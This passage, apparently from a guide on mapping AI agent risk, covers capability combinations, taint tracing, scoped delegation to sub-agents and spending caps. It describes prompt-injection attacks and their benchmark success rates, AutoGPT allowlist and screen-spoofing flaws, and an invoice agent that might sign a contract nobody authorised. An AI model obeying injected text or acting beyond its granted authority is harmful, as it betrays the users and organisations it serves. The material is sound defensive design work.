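The public account is a hard case for Meta's rule. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label on the permitted pairs in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but someone still has to decide which systems are sensitive before counting the properties. A company that doesn't count its public account as sensitive could pass the rule and still be badly embarrassed.

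The agent that changes production systems exposes a larger gap in Meta's rule, because it can do damage through a simple misunderstanding, without an attacker. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

The limit to one session is also a weakness if the agent's memory outlasts the session. Hostile text that an agent saves on Monday, in a session with no private data, can influence it on Tuesday when it opens the customer database. A map should therefore treat stored notes as untrusted input if an earlier session could have copied outside text into them.

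### Why checking combinations by hand fails

OpenAI recommends reviewing each ability both alone and in combination. This is manageable for the five tools of the office assistant, which form ten pairs. But the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. For *n* tools,

pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

triples = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) / 6

An agent with 30 tools has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 possible pairs of tools and 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 possible triples. At five minutes each, checking all 4,495 would take about 375 hours, or more than nine working weeks. Adding one more tool would create another 30 pairs and 435 triples. The reviewer would still miss any danger that requires more than three tools.

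The number of minutes is invented, and an experienced reviewer would skip most combinations as obviously harmless. But the reviewer would need some idea of what makes a combination dangerous, and it is quicker to write that idea down as a set of properties.

### Labelling tools by property

Someone can label each tool once, with properties such as "reads private data", "reads outside text", "sends data out" and "changes something important". For 30 tools and four properties, that is 120 judgements, and each new tool adds four. Software can then combine the labels of each agent's tools and flag any agent with a forbidden combination, whether the properties come from one tool or several.

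Besides read-only and destructive, the Model Context Protocol has standard labels for idempotent tools (repeating the same call has no further effect) and open-world tools (which reach outside their own environment). These four labels are too coarse to detect the trifecta, because none of them identifies private data and the open-world label doesn't separate reading outside text from sending data out. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, count five separate proposals for new labels.

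A developer's own labels for a tool are only hints, so software can instead assign labels by reading the tool's code or by running it and watching what it does. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compares the two approaches on a set of deliberately vulnerable servers. Running the servers in a sandbox caught all seven of those written in JavaScript, while reading the code missed them all. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) records separately whether a tool declares that it can contact outside services and whether it tried to do so when it ran. A tool that makes undeclared connections is suspicious. If a tool declares connections but makes none, the result is harder to interpret, because the test run may not have triggered the code that makes them.

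Labels also produce false alarms. An agent might have one tool that reads salaries and another that posts to a public website. A check based only on the labels would flag this agent even if software between the tools kept salary data from ever reaching the website.

### Tracing where untrusted data can flow

Data-flow tracing addresses this by recording connections as well as properties. IMDA calls the method taint tracing and recommends it for complex systems. It involves mapping every workflow to see how untrusted data could move through it. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), uses a similar method to find the points in a workflow that an attacker could exploit.

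In a simple version, the designer draws an arrow from one tool to another whenever the first tool's output can influence a call to the second. With 30 tools, there are at most 30 × 29 = 870 arrows. A program starts at each tool that reads outside text and follows the arrows, visiting each tool at most once. If it reaches "delete account", the designer should add an entry to the risk map. This search finds chains of any length, not just pairs and triples.

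In an ordinary agent, however, every tool's output goes into the same context, so all 870 arrows exist and outside text can influence every action. Tracing the arrows is therefore of little use until the designer removes some.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes several ways to limit what outside text can make an agent do. One is to divide the work between a model that plans the tool calls and another that reads outside text but cannot call tools. For example, the planner might request "take the date from this page and put it in the calendar" without seeing the page. A hostile page could supply the wrong date, but it couldn't add a step that searches the mail.

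Software can also label data while the agent runs. Anything derived from an untrusted page inherits the label "untrusted", and the software doesn't let untrusted data determine a sensitive action. It also labels private data and doesn't let the agent send it to an outside destination. This is close to a general solution to the confused deputy problem, because it tracks whose input determines how the program uses its authority. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks and relates that definition to the standard theory of keeping untrusted data from influencing trusted operations.

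The main practical problem is "label creep". After an assistant reads one outside page, everything it writes may count as untrusted, and it could then be blocked from sending messages. Someone has to decide when the software can safely remove a label. Tracking also slows the agent down. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents, including Codex, and found that none used tracking.

Tracing has to continue inside the tools as well. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) follows data through MCP servers, both from the agent's request into the server's operations and from outside sources back to the agent. General-purpose code analysers miss many of these paths because they often fail to recognise where an MCP tool begins and don't treat a web page that the tool returns to the model as a source of danger.

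### Browsers and command lines

All of these methods assume that each tool does something specific. A command line is one entry on the list, but it can run any program on the machine, including new ones the agent writes. A browser can use any website, including those where the employee is already logged in. Accurate labels for either tool would be "reads, writes and executes" and "may be irreversible", but these would apply to almost every deployment, so they would not be very informative.

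A list of permitted commands may not limit an agent to those commands. AutoGPT, a widely used open-source agent, had such a list, but its software checked only the first word of each line, so a line could start with an approved command and continue with a forbidden one. Kim and colleagues note that this could happen without an attacker, since the model might chain commands together on its own during a complex task.

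For general-purpose tools, the map should instead record which credentials the agent can access and which network addresses it can contact. A hypothetical coding agent whose only tool is a command line shows the difference this makes.

| | Original set-up | Restricted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Files it can read | The project and the developer's home folder | The project |
| Credentials it can find | A key to the company's cloud account | A key that can propose changes to one project |
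| Addresses it can contact | Any | The company's code server |
| Greatest possible loss | Everything in the cloud account | The local copy of the project, plus harmful proposals |

The tool list is the same in both columns. Willison similarly endorses running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their outgoing connections, and keeping login keys and home folders out of their reach. Codex runs commands in a sandbox with no network access by default, and needs the user's approval to run one outside it. Meta suggests starting a research assistant's browser without saved logins, which is equivalent to removing a key.

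Network restrictions need the same scrutiny as tools. An agent can still leak data through an approved address if outsiders can read what it posts there, so a public code-sharing site is riskier than a private server.

### Does the map overstate or understate the risk?

One objection to mapping everything an agent could do is that agents seldom use all their authority. An office assistant with permission to delete 40,000 messages might never delete more than three. Such a map makes the assistant look alarming, and a nervous organisation might reject a useful tool. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less supervised alternatives.

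The objection is reasonable for honest mistakes but much weaker for prompt injection, because an attacker can make the agent use a permission it normally ignores. Unused authority is also easy to remove. If the logs show that the assistant has never deleted more than three messages in a day, the mail service could enforce a limit of ten, which would reduce both the harm the agent could do and the risk shown on the map. An administrator can grant permissions needed only for rare jobs, such as closing the annual accounts, for a few hours at a time.

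The opposite objection, that the map understates the risk, is more serious, because a permitted action can still be wrong. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier is approved and the price is within the payment limit, so the agent could renew it. But renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. The map would list the payment as permitted but would not show the legal commitment. A partial remedy is to record what each action commits the organisation to and require separate approval for new commitments, though nobody can anticipate every commitment.

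Software flaws can also make an entry false. AutoGPT was supposed to write only inside its own workspace, but a flaw in how it handled file names let it write elsewhere, including over its own program files. Another flaw let a web page alter what appeared on the operator's screen, so the operator might approve one action while believing it was another. Kim and colleagues found that the AutoGPT repairs they examined dealt with the consequences of such attacks but left the agent open to the hostile instructions that caused them.

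An organisation can record what would happen if a limit failed, even though it can't list undiscovered flaws. For the coding agent, "cannot write outside the project folder" could become "the sandbox blocks writing outside the project folder; if it fails, the agent can change anything on this machine, which holds no other credentials".

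## Working out how authority passes to sub-agents

An agent that can call sub-agents can act through them, so its own tool list doesn't show everything it can do. To map delegation, an organisation traces a task from the person who sets it to the last tool call and records what each agent along the way could do.

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent why a supplier's invoice is higher than the purchase order. The first agent, at depth 0, asks a billing sub-agent, at depth 1, to compare the two documents. The sub-agent opens them with an accounting tool. The clerk's own login can read every invoice, pay up to $5,000 and send email. At each hand-off, the software can either pass on that credential or issue a narrower one:

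| Hand-off | Passing on the full credential | Issuing a narrower one |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk to first agent | Reads every invoice, pays up to $5,000, sends email | Reads this supplier's documents and drafts email, for one hour |
| First agent to sub-agent | The same | Reads one invoice and one order, for ten minutes |
| Sub-agent to accounting tool | The same, and whoever runs the tool could reuse the credential elsewhere | Works only at the accounting tool |

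If the invoice contains a prompt injection, a sub-agent with the full credential could pay the attacker $5,000, while one with the narrow credential could only return a false comparison. A false comparison is still dangerous because the first agent reads it and has more authority than the sub-agent. Narrowing the credential limits only what the sub-agent does itself, so if a sub-agent has read outside text, the map should treat its answers as outside text too.

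IMDA recommends that an agent's authority be non-transferable by default, so a sub-agent needs its own credential, not a copy. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Immuta's security chief, Michael Scott, argues that agents are lower-trust identities and shouldn't inherit everything their user can open. Passing on the full credential is still tempting because the sub-agent never runs into a missing permission and nobody has to work out what it needs. IMDA also warns that current systems for checking identity are typically designed for a single individual and have difficulty when agents start several sub-agents.

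### What OAuth token exchange records

OAuth is a common standard for letting one program use an account at another without the account holder's password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension through which a program can trade one credential for another. (The "token" in the title is a credential, and has nothing to do with the tokens a language model reads.)

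The program sends its credential to an authorisation server, which checks it and issues a new one. Under "impersonation", the new credential identifies only the clerk, and the accounting system can't tell that an agent is involved. Under "delegation", it identifies both the clerk and the program acting for the clerk. If that program hands the work on, the server can nest the earlier actor inside the later one. The billing sub-agent's credential might then contain:

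- **Subject:** the clerk
- **Permissions:** read invoices, pay invoices
- **Current actor:** the billing sub-agent
- **Earlier actor:** the first agent

This history is useful after an incident. Scott points out in the Help Net Security interview that a log recording only that a service account opened sensitive data doesn't show who authorised the access or why.

But the sub-agent in this example can still pay invoices, even though the history is complete and correct. Under the standard, the accounting system must base its decision on the main contents of the credential and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the system cannot refuse a payment on the grounds that the request came through an agent that should never make payments.

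The new credential is narrower only if the program requests a narrower one or the server requires it. A program can list the permissions it wants, but doesn't have to. Jones and colleagues suggest restricting permissions and lifetimes to prevent abuse, but leave the policy to each deployment. In one of their examples, a program trades a credential for a new one with the same three permissions and an expiry time about 50 minutes later than the original's.

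The first agent should also make the exchange itself and pass only the new credential to the sub-agent. The original credential normally stays valid, so if the sub-agent is given that broad credential to exchange, it ends up with both. Revoking the original doesn't necessarily revoke the new one, which is a good reason to make the new one expire quickly.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the OAuth standards. Its draft *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026) acknowledges that existing OAuth mechanisms don't by themselves guarantee that each new delegation only narrows the authority granted by the last. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and validate the delegation path across successive exchanges. Validation provides better evidence of the path, but it doesn't by itself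 reduce the authority the last agent can have.

### Scope and budgets in the Bounded Agents model

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, makes narrowing part of every hand-off. Every tool call passes through a gateway outside the model, which holds a signed record of what each agent in the session may do. An agent's scope has four parts:

- ***R***, the resources it may use
- ***A***, the types of action it may take
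- ***D***, the classes of data it may handle
- ***X***, the combinations of actions that it may not carry out in one session, such as reading a document and emailing an outsider

When an agent delegates, the gateway combines its scope with the standing scope of the sub-agent's role. It keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both, and merges the two lists of forbidden combinations:

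*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

In the invoice example, the combination might look like this:

| | First agent | Billing agent's standing role | Billing agent on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Invoices, orders, mailbox | Invoices, orders, payments | Invoices, orders |
| Actions | Read, edit, email outsiders | Read, pay, email outsiders | Read, email outsiders |
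| Data classes | Internal, confidential | Internal | Internal |
| Forbidden combinations | Edit + email outsiders | Read + email outsiders | Both of these |

The billing agent can make payments in its other work but not here, because the first agent has no authority to pay. This stops an agent from getting a payment or refund by asking another agent that can issue one. The ban on editing and emailing remains on the list, although the billing agent can no longer edit and the ban has no effect.

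The rule is awkward for specialist agents, though. A support agent can obtain refunds through a billing agent only if the support agent's own scope includes refunds. The agent at the top of the chain therefore needs every permission that any agent below it will use. A designer should keep that agent away from outside text as far as possible.

Muruaga also sets six ceilings at the start of a session: delegation depth, total blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. Agents cannot negotiate these ceilings, and a sub-agent's ceilings are never higher than those of the agent that delegated to it.

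Before each call, the gateway checks the agent's identity, scope and remaining budget, and confirms that the request belongs to the current session. High-impact actions need a single-use approval tied to their exact details. The gateway blocks anything it cannot log, and can block actions that don't fit the task declared at the start.

### Why reach cannot grow down the chain

Muruaga gives each resource a blast-radius score between 0 and 1. By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people and systems the resource affects, 40% on how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20% on how sensitive the data is. An agent's reach is the set of resources in its scope whose scores fit within its remaining budget:

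reach(*i*) = { *r* in *R*(*i*) : blast(*r*) ≤ ceiling(*i*) − used(*i*) }

The theorem is that a sub-agent can never reach a resource that its delegating agent could not. To prove it, take any resource *r* within the sub-agent's reach:

1. *r* is in the sub-agent's list of resources. That list is an intersection, so *r* is also in the delegating agent's list.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than the delegating agent's, and it inherits the amount already used. Its remaining budget is therefore no larger.
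3. The score of *r* fits within the sub-agent's remaining budget, so it also fits within the delegating agent's.
4. *r* is therefore within the delegating agent's reach.

The same argument applies at every hand-off, so nothing further down the chain can reach more than the first agent could.

For example, suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2, which leaves 0.8. Under Muruaga's default, the sub-agent's ceiling is 70% of the first agent's, or 0.7. The 0.2 already used counts against that ceiling too, so the sub-agent has 0.5 left. The scores below are Muruaga's illustrations, and both agents have all four resources in scope.

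| Resource | Score | Within the first agent's reach? | Within the sub-agent's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared team document | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's personal record | 0.72 | Yes | No |
| Sending an outside email | 0.78 | Yes | No |
| Production database | 0.88 | No | No |

### How much the theorem guarantees

The proof is correct, but it relies heavily on its assumptions. An intersection cannot be larger than either of the original sets, so the result follows almost immediately if software outside the model computes the intersections and tracks the budget. If an agent can reach a tool without going through the gateway, perhaps with a forgotten key in a configuration file, the theorem doesn't apply to that tool.

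Muruaga acknowledges that the theorem also allows reach to stay the same at every hand-off. An organisation could pass on the full scope each time, leave the ceilings unchanged, and still satisfy the theorem. The 70% default tightens the limit, reducing an initial ceiling of 1.0 to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, after five hand-offs.

People assign the scores. If someone had rated the customer's record 0.45 instead of 0.72, the sub-agent in the example could reach it, and the proof would still hold, because it requires only that the scores be the same throughout the chain.

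The theorem also does not show that a permitted action is the right one. Muruaga deliberately leaves checks on the details of a call, such as the amount or recipient of a payment, to other software.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, express this kind of limit as an inequality:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

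Proofs about scope concern only the last term. If someone has labelled a confidential document as public, the software can follow its rules perfectly and still release it.

Their system, from engineers at Volkswagen and Scania, has a similar rule for hand-offs. It allows only the tools and memory that both agents are permitted to use, applies the smaller budget and the stricter security profile, and requires human approval if either agent's rules do. They prove that this combination is the least restrictive one that satisfies both sets of rules. In their evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8% of events that violated policy and completed 86.9% of tasks.

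### Sibling sub-agents and fan-out

The reach theorem covers a single chain, but an agent can start several sub-agents at once. Suppose an agent with $30 left starts three sub-agents, each with a $30 ceiling. Each chain obeys the rule on ceilings, because no sub-agent has a larger budget than the agent that started it, but together the three could spend $90. Under Muruaga's model, each sub-agent has to start from the delegating agent's running total. The model doesn't specify whether sibling sub-agents then draw on one shared total, and it is also unclear whether they share one blast-radius budget.

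Tripathi and colleagues identify this problem and add a conservation rule:

amount kept by the agent + sum of its sub-agents' shares ≤ amount remaining

An agent with $30 could keep $6 and give $8 to each of three sub-agents. The software has to reserve each share in one indivisible step, or two sub-agents starting at the same moment could claim the same $8. If every sub-agent that delegates divides its own share the same way, total spending stays within $30.

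Another draft, the IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), requires programs that share a budget to use the same authoritative record of it. A deployment that can't enforce this must restrict the budget to one program or promise only a limit per program. A risk map should likewise record "$30 per sub-agent", and use "$30 per run" only if the sub-agents share an authoritative record of the budget.

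A limit on depth does little to control the number of agents, which can reach 1 + *f* + *f*² + … + *f*ᵈ for fan-out *f* and depth *d*:

| Depth | Fan-out | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 111 |
| 1 | 200 | 201 |

A maximum depth of 1 would forbid the arrangement with six agents and allow the one with 201. None of Muruaga's six ceilings limits fan-out directly. A shared cost ceiling limits it indirectly, because each sub-agent adds to the cost, but a modest budget can still pay for many cheap sub-agents.

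Limiting fan-out also makes sub-agents easier to supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual framework from Google DeepMind, borrows the management idea of "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For agents, this is the number that a person or a supervising agent can oversee with an acceptably low error rate. The number depends on the task, so a company that is comfortable with 50 sub-agents sorting documents might allow only two that issue refunds.

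### What the Bounded Agents evaluation tested

Muruaga's evaluation covers 3,154 instances, of which only 99 test chains of delegation. Most of the rest test forbidden combinations and the check against the declared task. The delegation cases involve between two and eight hand-offs, and the software made the expected decision in every one, allowing 23 and refusing 76, which is evidence that the code follows its own rules.

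The main security experiment uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks. After the model's first legitimate tool call, Muruaga's test software inserted the attacker's call, as if the attacker had taken over the model completely. The results therefore measure the gateway's protection, not the model's resistance to attack. Muruaga also tested the gateway on prepared cases from a second benchmark, InjecAgent, without running a model.

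| Test | Attacks that succeeded without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, data theft | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

The high figure for direct harm comes from attacks that need only one permitted action, so rules against combinations of actions can't stop them. In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks got through. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four succeeded because no rule forbade reading followed by deletion.

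An incomplete list of forbidden combinations can greatly weaken protection against data theft. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. Attackers can also split a theft across two sessions, because the gateway's record of past actions resets with each session.

The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 pairings of tasks and attacks, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. A real approver would take longer and might approve an attack. With simulated approval, completion fell by 13 points on workplace-chat tasks but did not fall on travel tasks.

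Muruaga also ran Progent, an existing system that restricts agents' tools through written policies. Progent reduced successful attacks to zero in every domain available for the comparison, with similar task completion. The absence of data theft is therefore good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model, but it doesn't show that the delegation rules add anything. The evidence for those rules is the proof and the 99 cases.

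### How instructions get lost

Software can pass a scope unchanged through any number of hand-offs, but instructions in ordinary language can get lost because each agent may rewrite the task for the next. For example, the clerk might add, "Don't contact the supplier before Friday." If the first agent then tells its sub-agent only to "compare these documents and clear up any discrepancy", the sub-agent never receives the restriction.

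If each hand-off preserves a constraint with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the constraint survives *n* hand-offs with probability 0.95ⁿ. A task with three such constraints fares worse:

| Hand-offs | One constraint survives | All three survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 77% | 46% |
| 10 | 60% | 21% |

The 0.95 is invented, and only experiments on multi-agent systems can supply real figures. It is also doubtful that losses at each hand-off are independent. If 5% of constraints were so vague that the first agent always dropped them, and the other 95% always survived, the survival rate would be 95% however long the chain. But an agent with a long and cluttered context might lose more than 5% at a single hand-off.

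Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem with the "zone of indifference", their term for the range of instructions that an agent carries out without questioning them. If a request doesn't trigger a safety rule, each agent passes it along, and a small misunderstanding can reach the end of the chain. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to check them. This would catch some errors, but a sub-agent that never received the Friday restriction has no reason to ask about it.

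Where possible, it is safer to enforce the constraint through permissions, in this case by withholding outgoing email until Friday. Many constraints, such as "don't sound as if we're accusing them", have no equivalent permission, but the software can attach the clerk's original words to every hand-off, which at least prevents loss through paraphrase. The IETF draft on agent delegation similarly aims to keep a grant's conditions attached to it, in a form the recipient can check.

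### Who is accountable for a sub-agent's actions

In a long chain, the person who set the task cannot realistically audit a sub-agent several hand-offs away. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this can create an "accountability vacuum". They propose making each agent accountable to the one that delegated to it. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, then B is accountable to A for all of it, including C's part. B checks C's work and sends A a signed report along with the result. A then checks B's own work and the evidence that B verified C's.

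A signature proves only who wrote the report, so a compromised B could sign a false one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. Muruaga's design relies less on B, because the gateway checks every action and keeps a log that the agents cannot alter. But every tool call must then go through a gateway that everyone trusts, which is easier to arrange within one company than between several. When a chain crosses company boundaries, contracts and signed reports may be the only practical option.

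Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", predefined points in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and get fresh authority from a person. Accepting liability is useful when the agent belongs to a supplier that can pay compensation. Within one company, all the agents have the same owner, so only the second option is of much use. The framework calls for stricter firebreaks before irreversible actions. In the clerk's case, the obvious place is just before any payment.

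Too many firebreaks would encourage automation bias. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against including people in a chain just to take the blame for outcomes they cannot control. The approver named in the risk map should therefore be able to see the original request and the chain of hand-offs, and have the authority to stop the task.

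## Calculating how much an agent can spend

Four kinds of spending contribute to an agent's cost exposure:

| Kind of spending | Example | What determines the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Tokens for a long research task | Length of each run and number of agents |
| Paid tools and cloud resources | Web searches, rented servers | Number of calls, and how long a resource stays on |
| Purchases and refunds | A $50 refund | The payment system's limits |
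| Use of stolen credentials | A thief runs other jobs on the company's key | The account's limits, and how soon someone notices |

Each kind of spending needs its own limit. A support agent might use two cents' worth of tokens to issue a $50 refund, so a cap on tokens does little to limit refunds. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats a budget as a list of separate amounts, such as money, paid calls and disclosures to particular recipients. By default, an agent can't exchange one for another. A thief with the company's key can bypass every limit in the agent's software by sending requests straight to the model provider.

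### OWASP's "Unbounded Consumption"

*LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, covers applications that let users make excessive, uncontrolled use of a language model. This can produce a huge bill, make the service unavailable, or let an attacker collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. An attack that deliberately runs up a pay-per-use bill is called "denial of wallet". OWASP recommends limits on input size, quotas for each user, timeouts, and caps on queued and total actions.

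User quotas need adjusting for agents. Ten requests an hour is a meaningful limit for a chatbot that calls the model once per request, but an agent might call the model 200 times for a single request, so its quota should count model calls or money spent. The category mainly covers the cost of running models, so an organisation that follows the advice still needs separate limits on purchases and refunds.

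### The cost of a long run

Because the whole context goes back to the model at every step, the model processes the early text again and again. Suppose the fixed prompt, which holds the instructions and tool descriptions, has *S* tokens, and each step adds *a* tokens. Step 1 sends *S* tokens, step 2 sends *S* + *a*, and step *n* sends *S* + (*n* − 1)*a*. Over *n* steps,

total input = *nS* + *a*(0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *nS* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

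With *S* = 10,000 and *a* = 2,000, a run of 20 steps uses 580,000 input tokens and a run of 200 steps uses 41.8 million, about 72 times as many.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens, so input costs $4.64 for the shorter run and $334.40 for the longer one. Output tokens cost $40 per million, but the model generates each one only once. If a quarter of the tokens added at each step are output, the output tokens cost $4 over 200 steps.

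Caching greatly reduces the input cost. The provider keeps a processed copy of text it has already received and charges less to reuse it. Reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the price of writing to the cache as 25% above the ordinary input price, or $10 per million tokens for this model. Over 200 steps, the agent would write 408,000 tokens and read 41.4 million, which would cost about $12 in total.

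But the cache lasts only five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. It can expire during a slow tool call or a wait for human approval, and changing the tool definitions invalidates all of it. If the cache failed at every step, each step would incur the charge for writing the entire context to the cache, which costs more than not caching.

Summarising the agent's history reduces the total number of tokens. If the software replaces the history with a 5,000-token summary after every 20 steps, for example, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square.

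| 200-step run | Input tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| No caching or summarising | 41.8 million | $334 |
| Caching works at every step | 41.8 million | $12 |
| Caching fails at every step | 41.8 million | $418 |
| Summary every 20 steps, no caching | 7.2 million | $58 |

The summarising figure includes the calls that write the summaries. A summary can omit a restriction the user gave at the start, so a cheaper run may be riskier. The risk map should use $418 as the greatest possible loss, though $12 is a better guide to an ordinary bill.

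Paid tools add their own fees. In an August 2025 price list, Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the tokens in the results. Those results stay in the context, so their tokens are billed again at later steps.

### How sub-agents multiply the cost

For fan-out *f* and depth *d*, the sum that gives the number of agents, *N* = 1 + *f* + *f*² + … + *f*ᵈ, has a shorter form. Multiplying by *f* removes the 1 from the front of the sum and adds *f*ᵈ⁺¹ to the end, so *fN* = *N* − 1 + *f*ᵈ⁺¹. For *f* greater than 1, this gives

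*N* = (*f*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (*f* − 1)

Here is the cost with a fan-out of 4, if every agent does one uncached 20-step run at $4.64:

| Depth | Agents | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $23 |
| 2 | 21 | $97 |
| 3 | 85 | $394 |

At depth 3, 64 of the 85 agents are on the lowest level, so lowering the maximum depth to 2 cuts the cost by about three-quarters. Fan-out can be far higher than 4. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents.

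Delegation can also save money. One agent working for 200 steps uses 41.8 million input tokens, while ten agents working for 20 steps each use 5.8 million in total, because each starts with an empty history. The saving depends on dividing the work into separate parts. If all ten agents have to read the same documents, much of the saving is lost.

### Limits per call, run, day and account

| Limit | What it contains | What it leaves open |
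|---|---|---|
| Per call | One oversized answer or payment | Any number of calls |
| Per run | A loop that never finishes | Any number of runs |
| Per day | A sudden flood of runs | A smaller loss that continues for weeks |
| Per account | Everything billed to the account, including a thief's use of its keys | Other accounts that the agent can use |

A limit on the number of calls caps spending only if each call has a maximum price. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compares queries that cost $0.0015 with ones that cost $0.19 because the model reasons at length. At 100,000 queries a day, the difference is $18,850 a day.

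The map should also record whether a limit is an alert or a hard stop. OpenAI's *Spend limits* says that an alert only sends a notification, while a hard limit makes further requests fail. In 2024, Willison welcomed a monthly project cap because OpenAI promised to reject requests above it, but a customer later reported in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the caps were now only notifications. OpenAI offers hard limits again, but an organisation should test any limit it relies on by setting it very low and trying to exceed it.

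Products also differ in what their caps count and when the caps take effect. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates Anthropic's cap for a single agent session. The agent had a 10-cent cap but spent 12 cents, because Anthropic checks the total only between model requests. Docker's *Budget* describes a similar cap for Docker's agent software, which sets no budget by default. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes monthly caps that each apply to one service in one project.

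| Product | Scope | When the cap takes effect | A gap to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic session budget | One session, including sub-agents | Between model requests | Counts only token costs |
| Docker budget | One session, including sub-agents | Between turns | Restarting the server resets the count; a model with no listed price counts as free |
| OpenAI hard limit | A project or organisation, per month | After a short delay | Recorded spending can slightly exceed the cap |
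| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project, per month | After a delay; requests already running finish | Rented storage and computing keep charging |

Some organisations write their own spending cap based on the costs an agent reports. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* warns that the dollar figures from its agent development kit are estimates calculated on the customer's side, not billing data. One of the kit's usage fields also undercounts once an agent starts sub-agents, so a cap based on that field would trigger too late.

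### How parallel calls overshoot a cap

A single agent that checks its spending between calls can exceed the cap by at most the cost of one call. Parallel agents can exceed it by much more. Suppose 85 agents share a $400 cap, and the software adds each call's cost to the total only when the call ends. The recorded total is $399.99. All 85 agents check it at the same moment, see that it is below the cap, and make a $2 call each, which brings the total to $569.99.

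In general,

overshoot ≤ number of calls in progress × greatest cost of one call

which here is 85 × $2 = $170. Even one call can be large compared with a small budget. *Agent Contracts* describes a system that stopped a runaway agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens only after it had used 56,000, *Agent Contracts* (2026) reports.

### Reserving the money first

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents under resource limits, separates a check from a reservation. A check confirms that there is enough money left but doesn't set any aside, so 85 agents can all pass it at once. A reservation works like the hold a hotel places on a credit card:

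1. Before the call, the software works out the most the call could cost.
2. It subtracts that amount from the shared balance in one indivisible step, or refuses the call if the balance is too low.
3. After the call, it charges the actual cost and returns the rest.

If the 85 agents share $100 and each call could cost $2, the software allows 50 calls and holds back the other 35. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared the two approaches for parallel agents. An uncoordinated counter exceeded its cap in all 30 trials, while a properly locked counter never did.

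Reservations can block legitimate work, because the maximum possible cost of a call is often far above its actual cost. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost. If the 50 calls turn out to cost 40 cents each, the software has refused 35 calls even though the agents spent only $20 of the $100 budget. A more exact token count fixes most of this but adds one to two seconds to each call. For some reasoning models, the reservation can instead be too small, because they produce hidden reasoning tokens that the usual output limit doesn't cover. Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls for those models.

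The software also may not know whether a payment went through. Zhu and Wang give an example with a budget for two payments, one for each of two agents. Agent B makes its payment, and agent A sends its own, but the reply to A gets lost. After a timeout, the software assumes that A's payment failed and makes A's share available to B, which pays again. Then A's original payment completes, and the agents have made three payments on a budget for two.

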